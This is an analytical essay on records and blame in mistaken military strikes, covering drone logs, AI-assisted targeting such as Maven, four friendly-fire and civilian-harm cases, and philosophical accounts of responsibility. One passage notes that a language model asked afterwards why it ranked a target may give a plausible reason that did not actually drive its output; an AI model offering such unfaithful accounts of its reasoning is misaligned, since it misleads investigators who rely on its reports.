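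A strike drone usually destroys its own memory when it explodes, leaving only the data it had already sent back and the control station's record of what it sent to the drone. Investigators can tell from the station's log that an order to break off was sent, but, like the operator, they can't tell whether it arrived. Sometimes they have little more than debris, as after the drone attack in Zaporizhzhia. A hardened recorder could survive some crashes, but it adds weight and cost to a weapon that an army wants to be cheap.

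Even when the station's and the drone's records both survive, their clocks may disagree, which can make a timely order look late. Suppose the station sent "break off" at 14:03:48 by its own clock, and the drone's last report shows that it could no longer turn away after 14:03:46. The operator seems to have been two seconds too late. But an earlier test message left the station at 14:03:00 by the station's clock and reached the drone at 14:02:57 by the drone's. If the delay stayed the same, the order would have reached the drone at 14:03:45 by the drone's clock, one second before it was too late. In that case the operator acted in time, and investigators would have to find out why the drone didn't turn away. Drones often set their clocks by satellite navigation signals, which an enemy may be jamming or faking.

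Other records stay secret for years. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a helicopter attack in Barisha, Syria, during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. It killed two men, and a third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim that he was a civilian casualty and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only this year, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that the software aided is still classified. The Navy's report on the USS Gettysburg is also partly redacted.

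Some investigators have clearances, so they can be given information that is kept from the public. According to Gulf News, the three senators who wrote about suspected AI failures asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access, and for greater public disclosure of their findings afterwards.

Suppliers can also make an investigation harder. A company may hold the logs on its own servers, treat the model's workings as a trade secret, or retire the version that the army used. An army can avoid most of these problems by writing access to the logs and the model into the contract, but it has to do so before an incident, because the supplier has more reason to agree while it is still trying to make the sale.

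### Explanations composed after the event

If nobody saved the reasons for a recommendation, investigators can ask the language model that made it, but its answer may be wrong. When asked why it ranked a vehicle fourth, for example, the model writes a new explanation, and it has no information from that day unless someone gives it the original data. Even with the data, it may give a plausible reason that had no influence on the ranking. People also invent tidy reasons for what they did in a hurry, so investigators should be just as careful with an operator's later account.

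A better method is to rerun the saved version of the model on the saved input, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the output labels a vehicle "military truck" and lists its shape as the reason. If engineers remove a tarpaulin from the picture and the label changes to "ambulance", the tarpaulin affected the original label, even though the listed reason was shape. Some programs produce partly random outputs, so the record also needs the settings that control the randomness, and engineers may have to repeat the run many times.

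A similar problem arises if, at the time of an attack, software drafts the justification and an officer signs it. The text records what the officer signed, but it may not describe anyone's reasoning.

### The 2024 strikes in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, near the Syrian border, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing beside it. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command, said machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. She added that the software found possible targets but didn't verify them, and that a human checked every step involving AI.

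Two years later, reporters asked whether AI had caused the error that killed al-Rawi. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the original investigation with The Independent, quotes two answers from a Central Command spokesperson. One was that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The other was that the military had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

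Airwars calls this an apparent contradiction. Both statements could be literally true, because investigators who never looked for AI would find no indication of it. Airwars, which has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments, says they cover whether civilians were harmed, not what technology helped select the target. If investigators did not look for AI, the lack of any indication is very weak evidence that it was not used.

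The second answer is also narrower than Airwars' summary suggests. The summary says the military can't tell whether it used AI in specific airstrikes generally, but the official wording concerns one strike and one list. In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, infers that the military is not keeping a record of its targeting assessments and can't trace the intelligence behind a strike. She may be right, but it's also possible that a record exists and the spokesperson had no access to it, or that Moore never meant every target that night. The military didn't produce a record that could show which explanation is correct.

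Even proof that Maven had found the car wouldn't show that AI caused the death, because the software might have identified the intended target correctly while people failed to notice a man standing next to it. Central Command says it found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage, but it has published nothing that would let an outsider check.

The public record of the deaths is little better. In its December 2024 report, the military admitted two civilian deaths but didn't specify whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria, according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. In a report the following July, the Pentagon confirmed one, an adult man. The condolence letter to al-Rawi's family didn't explain how he had died.

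### Rules on keeping records

No treaty on the conduct of war expressly requires armies to log what an AI system showed an operator, and negotiators in Geneva removed the word "traceable" from their draft text on autonomous weapons. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted a principle that its AI should be "traceable", with auditable methods and documentation. An army could satisfy that principle with good engineering documentation and still be unable to reconstruct a particular attack.

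The US National Archives comes closer with a general rule that agencies should keep records of their AI use and its results if they rely on them in making decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The rule isn't specific to the military, and Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies insulate their decisions from oversight by failing to record their exchanges with AI. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has gone further in one respect. Its then director said in 2025 that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products, Airwars reports. If that label stayed attached to a target through to the strike file, nobody would have to guess, as in al-Rawi's case, whether AI had been involved.

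Someone also has to receive and use the records, and the United States has moved backwards on this. The Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), found that a new platform for managing data on civilian harm had been on track for first use in October 2025 before officials ended its funding. Investigators could have used the platform, though it was not an AI log, to connect reports of deaths with particular strikes. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon may not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires, and recommended a plan for meeting the law. The under secretary for policy said reviews were under way and disagreed that the plan was needed.

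The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Officials told Turse that superiors prevent the remaining staff from investigating major incidents, including Minab. The center has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. If it uses the assistant to assess an AI-assisted strike, investigators will also need a record of the assistant's output.

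### The dispute over logging

Critics of heavy logging can point to the burden of sending video over a weak link and finding people to review it. Storing the video is much easier, since an hour at 2 megabits per second takes up 0.9 gigabytes and one ordinary disk could hold the video from 1,000 one-hour flights. Operators also have no time to fill in forms during an attack, but software can record most of the items automatically. To limit the burden further, an army can keep full records of attacks and brief ones of everything else.

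A log can also help the enemy, because a captured drone with a readable memory might reveal its launch point, its targets and its unit's methods. Engineers can reduce this risk with public-key encryption, in which one key locks a message and a different key unlocks it. The drone carries only the locking key, so it can write entries that neither it nor its captors can read afterwards. Encrypting the log doesn't protect a control station that the enemy seizes while it is running, since the operator's screen has to be readable.

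Surveillance of operators is a harder problem. If superiors can see every hesitation, operators may wait a few seconds before each click to look careful, or avoid asking questions that would show uncertainty. Civil aviation limits the use of cockpit recordings outside accident investigations partly for this reason. An army could keep routine logs away from an operator's superiors and record who opens them. It couldn't promise never to use them in a prosecution, because that would shield serious crimes.

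The most serious objection is that armies may use logs selectively against junior personnel. Software can time an operator's click to a tenth of a second, but it doesn't automatically record a general's demand for more targets or an official's decision to buy a cheaper link. Investigators who rely on such a log will find plenty of evidence about the operator and hardly any about the people who left the operator with 15 seconds. The operator could then end up in what scholars call a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

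Having no log wouldn't protect juniors either. Without the entry at 14:03:48, the operator in the example couldn't prove that the cancellation left the control station. It would be fairer to give the operator's lawyers the same access to the log as the investigators, and to record senior decisions in the same chain, including who set the pace, who accepted the known faults in the link and who approved the software version. Engineers can build such a log fairly easily, but only senior officers can order their own decisions to be included.

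## Four attacks in which communication failed, and who was held to account

In 2003 a US battery shot down a British jet, in 2015 US forces attacked an Afghan hospital, in 2020 Iran shot down an airliner, and in 2024 a US cruiser attacked American jets. Official investigators had enough records to reconstruct which messages went missing in each of these attacks on the wrong target. None involved modern AI. The crews of the two American air-defence systems relied on older automation, the Iranian crew relied on a radar display, and the crew that attacked the hospital chose the building by eye. The cases are still useful because the same questions about who knew what would arise if software had done more of the targeting.

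These four attacks were chosen because communication failed, so they can't show how often such errors happen or how often armed forces punish anyone for them. Inquiries rarely examine cases in which a crew notices a broken link and holds its fire.

### A Patriot battery and a British Tornado, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery, a ground unit with its own radar and missiles, was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were the target. They queried it with IFF (identification friend or foe), a system that calls aircraft by radio and recognises friendly ones by their coded reply. When no reply came, the crew fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main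 and David Williams.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very general because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the software. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

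The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown them a friendly jet on its way home. The board thought that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed and that the two airmen didn't know.

The crew knew they were working without their own communications equipment. They could not have learned within a minute that the Tornado's IFF was broken, and waiting could have killed them if the computer had been right. Their superiors had more time when they decided to put the battery into service before its equipment arrived, although leaving troops without protection from Iraqi missiles would also have been dangerous.

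Some of the weaknesses were known before the war. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 review of Patriot's performance that the military's encrypted IFF had performed very poorly. The same problem had appeared in many training exercises, and the board's members were puzzled that nobody had pushed through a thorough repair. Less than two weeks after the Tornado's loss, Patriot missiles also destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

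No punishment of the Patriot crew or their superiors appears to have become public. That seems fair for the crew, who did as they had been trained. The apparent lack of punishment is harder to defend for the people who had seen IFF fail in repeated exercises and had years to act. However, the British board had no authority over American officers, and responsibility for a long-neglected defect is usually spread among many of them.

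### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft that circles a target and fires cannon from its side, attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran it, counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. The crew was meant to support Afghan troops by attacking a different building, an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had occupied.

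General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described the sequence of events in November 2015, and US Central Command released a redacted report in April 2016. The crew took off early because they believed that troops on the ground were under attack, and they left without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. That list names places that forces must not attack, and it included the hospital. The aircraft's electronic systems then failed in flight. The crew could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages, so headquarters couldn't see the video or send them the missing information.

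After someone fired a missile at the aircraft, the crew moved farther away, which made their targeting equipment less accurate, and the coordinates for the intelligence building pointed to an open field. The crew looked for the nearest large building that matched the description they had received by radio, and settled on the hospital. When they later returned to their original position, the equipment pointed to the right building, but they kept the hospital as their target. The American commander on the ground, who authorised the attack, could see neither building.

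Voice radio still worked, so there was one more chance to stop the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the target's coordinates, which were the hospital's, to a headquarters at Bagram air base. Staff there had the no-strike list but didn't check the coordinates against it. The message arrived in time, from the right aircraft and with accurate coordinates, but nobody recognised them as the hospital's.

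The attack began at 2:08 a.m. By Campbell's account, MSF called an officer at Bagram at 2:20 to say that the Americans were hitting a hospital, but the commanders did not realize the mistake until 2:37, when the aircraft had already stopped firing. During those 17 minutes, the American command did not pass the warning on to the crew. MSF says the attack lasted about an hour, roughly twice the American figure.

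Central Command's investigators concluded that a combination of human error, faulty procedures and failed equipment caused the attack, and that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, one of them a general, through administrative measures that included suspension, removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. Nobody faced a criminal trial. The investigators said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

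MSF objected that these measures were out of proportion to the deaths, and that a lack of intent did not settle whether the attack was a serious violation of the law of war. It also called for an independent international commission because the US military was investigating itself. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to American officials only days before the attack, so it had good reason to ask why they never reached the aircraft.

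The failed data link is only a partial excuse. It explains why the crew didn't receive the list electronically, but they knew that the link was down and that they had left without a briefing. They could have asked Bagram by voice whether the building was on the list. Staff at Bagram had the list in front of them, so the aircraft's electronics don't explain their failure to check it.

### Flight PS752, 2020

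On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukraine International Airlines passenger jet minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. The Iranian government denied responsibility for three days before admitting that its missiles had hit the plane.

Iran's civil aviation investigators said in their final report, published in March 2021, that the crew of a mobile missile launcher had moved it that night and failed to realign it, so its direction readings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport on a normal route, but the launcher's display showed it in a different direction and on a threatening course. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through, and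 he fired two missiles without receiving an answer.

Under the unit's procedures, an operator who couldn't reach the centre was not allowed to fire. This approval rule existed only as an instruction. The launcher still worked without a permission message, so a frightened operator who thought he saw a cruise missile could override the rule by pressing a button.

The operator probably didn't know about the misalignment, though the crew could have found it by checking the system after the move. But he knew he had no approval to fire, so the bad communications link explains why he had to decide alone but not why he fired. Iran's report attributes the main error to him.

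Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, and Ukraine both rejected that explanation as incomplete. Ukraine's foreign minister called the Iranian report a cynical attempt to hide the true causes, and the head of Canada's transportation safety board said that Iran had described what happened without explaining why. In June 2021, a Canadian forensic team found no evidence of a premeditated attack and concluded that the operator had probably acted on his own. It still held Iran's senior civil and military authorities responsible, because they had put air defences on high alert around a busy airport without closing the airspace or warning airlines.

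In April 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten people. It sentenced the commander of the launcher to at least ten years in prison and the other nine to between one and three years. The court didn't publish their names. The judgment was open to appeal, so the sentences served may differ from those announced. Families of the dead called the trial a sham. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice that July, arguing among other things that it had not prosecuted the case fairly or transparently.

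The critics of the senior officials may be right even if the court judged the commander correctly. The commander committed a serious breach by firing without permission, whatever his superiors had done. But only they could have kept the airliner on the ground, and they knew their missile crews were expecting an attack.

### USS Gettysburg and the American jets, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was helping to protect. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and both survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it, according to Air Force Times.

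The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, with heavy redactions. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to insufficient joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the carrier strike group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, loudly if necessary, when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The short summary does not mention the faulty equipment, which takes up much of TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

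**Before the attack.** Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the group but had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. It rejoined the group in the Red Sea about three days before the shootdown and did not help plan that evening's air strikes on Yemen's Houthi forces. A group official told investigators that he would have liked more than two days of sailing together before the deployment, because the crews never had time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

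The strike aircraft launched at about 5 p.m. The data network through which ships and jets share their positions, Link 16, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he had called his superiors to raise concerns. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* notes that the group spent several hours defending itself against missiles and drones.

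The cruiser was also landing its own helicopter, so the crew reduced the coverage of its main radar until shortly before the attack. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead had problems too. People on Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft were back on the carrier, and someone had marked the two returning jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship's team then identified them as anti-ship missiles.

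Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks, and the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly. Sometimes IFF showed old data, sometimes it didn't display the encrypted replies of friendly aircraft, and sometimes its data didn't match those from a network that combines the radar pictures of several ships and aircraft. Several crew members knew about these failures and described them to investigators. But the sailors on duty at the time of the shootdown did not know that IFF wasn't working, and nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command.

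This gap matters because a missing reply means something different when the system is broken. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 20 objects are flying near the ship, of which 19 are friendly jets and one is a hostile missile that never replies. If the system misses a share *f* of the friendly replies, the probability that an object without a reply is hostile is about

1 / (1 + 19*f*).

If the system misses 1% of friendly replies, the probability that a silent object is a missile is 84%. It falls to 51% if the system misses 5%, and to 15% if it misses 30%. A sailor who believes that IFF works has a strong reason to treat the silent object as a missile, while one who sees the same screen but knows that IFF is failing should think it is most likely a friend. The Patriot crew in 2003 also received no IFF reply, though in that case the fault was probably on the aircraft.

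IFF on such a ship can also automatically block a shot. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this type, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the ship automatically queries a target before every shot and cannot fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. When the ship's computers lose that reply, the shot is no longer blocked, and the crew gets no warning.

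Eyer wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so his details may be unreliable. He says one operator had earlier received a reply identifying the jet as friendly, but the ship lost track of the jet during the helicopter landing and mistook it for a missile when it reappeared. He says a second operator recognised the jet's radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the computer did not pass the report on. According to Eyer, either operator might have prevented the attack by speaking up. The official findings support parts of his account, including the reduced radar coverage and the missing IFF replies.

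The cruiser fired its first missile at about 11:25 p.m. Around that time, a military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed that a supposed enemy missile was showing as a friendly aircraft. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the group's staff, gave no order to cease fire or break off for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear the calls to stop.

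Even a quick order would probably have come too late for the first jet, but it could have prevented the second shot about a minute later. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stepped in before that second shot.

The group used what the Navy calls command by negation, in which subordinate commanders act on their own judgement unless the admiral overrules them. His staff's silence therefore allowed the second missile to be fired. The radio worked well enough for the warning to reach them, but no one made a decision during those five minutes.

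**Faults across the fleet.** An unnamed Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the problem connecting IFF to other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the ships' Aegis air-defence system and started 15 training initiatives.

It is less clear who knew about the software faults beforehand. The officer said that the Navy "discovered" the wider IFF problem in connection with the shootdown. Eyer claims that engineers ashore rushed the software, delivered it with several faults, and did not tell the crew. If he is right, people in the Navy's engineering command had the knowledge and power to prevent the software failure, and the captain had neither. If the engineers learned of the faults only afterwards, they would be to blame for weak testing instead. The public record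 doesn't settle when they knew, which could change the whole distribution of blame.

Investigators put most of the blame on the commanding officer. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes them as calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose, Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* and The Washington Times (2025) quote the same words, while TWZ has "responsible" in place of "reasonable". Four outlets agree against one, so the investigators almost certainly wrote "reasonable". The difference matters because lawyers also apply a standard of reasonableness to such decisions.

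The investigators' case against the captain is that the ship had faulty equipment and a poorly prepared watch, and that he had the ability to understand and mitigate both. They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain it, but acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. They did not claim that he knew his equipment was failing that night, so the charge is that he should have known. This is fair for the crew's training and the failures that his own sailors had noticed, because he had commanded the ship since February 2023. It is much weaker for a software fault that other ships also had, unless someone had told him about it.

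The finding also depends on how much information was available in the combat centre. Task & Purpose quotes the investigators' conclusion that people across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". That is plausible, because the jets were flying towards their own carrier and somebody on it knew they were friendly. But information spread across several ships is of little use to a captain if nobody passes it to him. The conclusion therefore implies that everyone who had some of that information and didn't pass it on shares the blame.

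Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also faulted himself when he signed off on the investigation. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency. Such an admission from a senior commander makes it harder to treat the shootdown as one captain's mistake, but no consequence for him was announced.

**What happened to those involved.** The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) records that Captain John Lucas relieved Hodges on 30 January 2025 and gives no cause. Several news reports also say that the Navy "relieved" Hodges, a word the Navy uses for any handover, not only a dismissal. Officials told Military.com that the change was on schedule and the circumstances were regular, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025). The Washington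 Times likewise describes his two years in command as a standard tour. By contrast, after the Truman collided with a merchant ship two months after the friendly fire incident, the Navy openly said that it had removed the carrier's captain over a loss of confidence.

Hodges may still have received a punishment that the Navy has kept private. The Navy redacted the names of those responsible and any penalties, and Fleet Forces Command says only that "appropriate accountability actions" followed. A senior officer told reporters that these actions covered "all the operators involved" and that he felt no obligation to publish the results. Taken literally, "operators" would exclude the people who wrote the software, approved it or scheduled the training. He may have meant the word more loosely, but the public can't check without the results. Privacy is a reasonable ground for withholding a junior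 sailor's name, but it doesn't explain why the Navy can't say how many people it punished or at what rank.

Secrecy also did harm inside the Navy. Aircrew accounts of the shootdown appeared on social media during the following year, and investigators found that the crews were upset because nobody seemed to be fixing the problem or being held accountable for it.

### Did blame follow knowledge and power?

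In all four cases, someone on the attacking side, or in the same country's civil authorities, could have identified the target before the first shot. Allied air controllers were expecting Tornados back from Iraq, staff at Bagram had the hospital on a list, Tehran's air traffic controllers knew which airliner had just taken off, and people on the Truman were waiting for their own jets. The information did not reach the person who fired, or nobody recognised it in time.

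| | Who knew of the failure? | Could those who fired have known? | Who could have repaired it? | Whom did the authorities punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew and their superiors knew that equipment was missing; probably nobody knew that the jet's IFF had failed | Not about the IFF, in one minute | Planners who deployed the battery; managers of the IFF programme | Nobody, as far as is public |
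| Kunduz, 2015 | The aircrew knew that the data links were down and the briefing had not taken place | Yes, by asking Bagram to check the target | Maintenance staff; headquarters, by using the radio | 16 people, including a general, by administrative measures |
| PS752, 2020 | The operator knew he had no approval but probably not that the launcher was misaligned | Yes, by checking the alignment | The launcher's crew; senior officials could have closed the airspace | Ten people, the launcher's commander most severely |
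| Gettysburg, 2024 | Some of the ship's crew, but not the sailors on watch | Yes, according to the investigators | The ship's officers in part; Navy engineers and contractors for the software | Unpublished |

Blame did not always stop at the person who fired. There is no sign that the Patriot crew faced consequences for firing, and those disciplined over Kunduz included a general. The Gettysburg investigators criticised the strike group's admiral as well as the ship's captain. Eyer had feared that the Navy would offer up a "sacrificial captain" to avoid harder questions. The published findings are most critical of the captain, but they are not limited to the captain.

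Blame also did not consistently follow knowledge and power. It did so most clearly for the commander of the Iranian launcher, who knew he lacked approval and could have waited. It did so partly at Kunduz, where the military punished people at several levels but withheld most of the reasons, so outsiders can't compare each penalty with what that person knew. The Tornado case fits the pattern only in that the people who knew least were not punished, since those who knew more were not punished either.

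Most of the people missing from the table's last column had earlier created or accepted the conditions for failure. They include whoever sent a battery to war without its communications equipment, left a known weakness in IFF unrepaired or kept Tehran's airspace open. No public penalty is known for any of them, and the Navy has not announced any punishment over the Aegis software. The term "moral crumple zone" describes the position of an operator who is blamed for decisions like these.

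Some of this has an innocent explanation. A decision to postpone a repair may have involved 20 people, each with a defensible reason and a limited budget, and punishing all of them could discourage engineers from reporting faults. This explanation fits the Aegis software, if its makers didn't know what was wrong, better than it fits Tehran's airspace, where a few officials could have made one decision in a few hours.

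It also matters who investigates. The American military investigated itself over Kunduz and Gettysburg, and Iran investigated itself over PS752. Britain examined an American mistake in 2003 and could be frank about the Patriot's software and training, but it couldn't discipline anyone in the US Army. MSF demanded an outside commission to get that independence for Kunduz, though it could not have punished anyone either.

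## When bad communication reduces moral responsibility

An operator who helped to kill the wrong people may have an excuse if they did not know the target was wrong or could not stop the attack, because blame usually requires both knowledge and control. A failed communication channel can undermine both, but it excuses fewer people than it might seem to.

### The argument from knowledge and control

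The case for excusing the operator has four steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew or should have known that it might happen (the knowledge condition) and could have acted otherwise (the control condition).
2. A distant operator learns about the target, and affects the weapon, only through the channel.
3. When the channel fails, the operator may therefore be unable to learn that something is wrong or to do anything about it.
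4. So a failed channel can excuse the operator.

This conclusion covers only the operator's responsibility for one harm. The commander may still be to blame, and the operator may be to blame for an earlier act, such as launching the drone at all.

Operators also learn from training, briefings and earlier flights, so the claim that they learn only through the channel is too strong. An operator who has learned that only 27 of every 100 flagged vehicles are hostile has a reason to doubt the label "military truck" even when nothing on the screen suggests it is wrong.

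Philosophers also dispute the control condition. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be to blame even if they could not have acted otherwise. Suppose the operator clearly sees a red cross and decides to let the attack go ahead, without knowing that the link failed a minute earlier. No cancellation could have arrived, yet most people would blame the operator for that decision, even if they would not blame the operator for the deaths. The failed link fully excuses the operator only if they tried to cancel, or would have tried with a clearer picture.

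### Four versions of the ambulance attack

In all four versions, the commander has approved the attack and the operator notices the possible red cross 20 seconds before impact. The state of the link determines how much the operator is to blame.

When the link works, the operator can turn the drone away by cancelling in time. If the operator recognises the cross and has time to act but does nothing, both conditions for blame are met. An operator who looks carefully but mistakes the cross for a stain is much less to blame, because a careful person could make that mistake.

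**The link is bad and the operator knows it.** The drone has failed to answer 4 of the last 10 commands. The operator orders an attack, then tries to cancel it, but the cancellation never arrives. The operator had little control in the last seconds, but had more before ordering the attack and already knew that a later correction might fail. The question is then whether it was right to send the order. In Devitt's terms, people are reckless if they foresee a harm and do nothing to prevent it, and negligent if they never consider a probable harm. An operator who ignored the missing replies could be either. A commander who heard about them and insisted on the attack would take on much of the blame. But accepting the risk may have been justified if the target was about to fire on a town.

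Suppose the link has failed and a software fault makes the screen show a good connection, so the operator can't know. The operator sends the cancellation with 12 seconds to spare, but it has no effect. The operator did everything that anyone could ask and is not to blame. If no reasonable test would have found the fault, no one else is to blame either.

**The link has failed because someone postponed its repair.** The operator sees the same screen and presses the same key as in the case of the undiscoverable fault. But a week earlier, a signaller had reported that the screen sometimes showed a connection that didn't exist, and a maintenance officer had postponed the repair to keep the drone flying. The operator has the same excuse as before, because their knowledge and control are the same. The maintenance officer, however, may be to blame, which investigators would miss if they examined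 only the events of that minute.

### Blame for earlier choices

Now suppose the operator had switched off a link warning that morning because it was annoying. By the time of the attack, this operator knew as little about the failure as the operator who faced an undiscoverable technical fault, but could have known more.

The philosopher Holly Smith analysed such cases in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). She distinguished the "benighting" act, by which people keep themselves ignorant, from the wrongful act they later commit unwittingly. In her example, a doctor fails to keep up with the medical journals and then harms a baby with a treatment that recent research had shown to be dangerous. Smith asked whether such a person is to blame for the harm or only for the earlier failure.

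Blaming an operator only for switching off a warning has a drawback, and so does also blaming them for any deaths that result. On the first view, an operator whose drone destroyed an ambulance deserves no more blame than one who switched off the warning and harmed nobody. On the second, blame depends partly on luck. An army can reduce the problem by penalising people for disabling warnings whether or not anyone dies.

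Philosophers use "tracing" to mean following blame back to an earlier choice. A fair case for tracing has to show that the choice was wrong given what the person knew then, foreseeably risked this kind of harm, and contributed to the harm.

The maintenance officer could have estimated the risk, even without being able to foresee this particular ambulance. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 attacks need cancelling. If the link is repaired, 2% of cancellations fail, so on average fewer than one wrongful attack goes ahead. If it is not repaired, 31% fail, and about six go ahead. Knowing that the delay would probably lead to several wrongful attacks is enough for blame, unless grounding the drones would have done more harm.

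| Who | What they could know beforehand | What they could do | What could excuse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Reports of dropouts | Restrict missions; choose a safer lost-link behaviour | Nobody passed the reports on |
| Maintainer | The fault itself | Repair the link or ground the drone | A superior overruled them |
| Buyer | Test results for the cheaper link | Pay for a second link | The supplier hid the results |
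| Designer | How the screen behaves when the link fails | Make a lost connection obvious | The army used the system in conditions that the designer had ruled out |

One objection to tracing is that so many people contribute to a failure that each has only a tiny share of the responsibility. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe a formula from other researchers that helps to answer it. A person's causal responsibility is

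1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly in what other people did, that would make this person's act decisive. Suppose any one of 20 officers could have got the link repaired by reporting the fault, and none did. Each officer's silence was decisive, so N is 0 and each scores 1, not 1/20. If two officers had each blocked the repair, and either could have blocked it alone, each would score 1/2. The formula concerns only causes, so an officer who scores 1 may still have an excuse.

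### Whether anyone is left to blame

If the operator has an excuse, there may be nobody to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines make this more likely. People normally blame an operator for misusing a machine and a manufacturer for a defect in it. But a machine that learns from its surroundings may behave in ways no engineer programmed and no operator can predict. Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control, and called the result a responsibility gap.

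Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Programmers can't foresee everything such a weapon will do and may have warned the army about its limits. The commander who launches it doesn't choose the particular target. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

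However, armies already cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. A shell with an undetectable flaw can land on a house, and few people reject all artillery for that reason. The undiscoverable link fault is similar and doesn't involve machine learning. Sparrow's defenders can reply that a shell doesn't select its target, whereas a weapon that searches for its own targets replaces a choice that a soldier would have had to answer for. This reply is good for such weapons but much weaker for a drone flying to a vehicle that a commander has approved.

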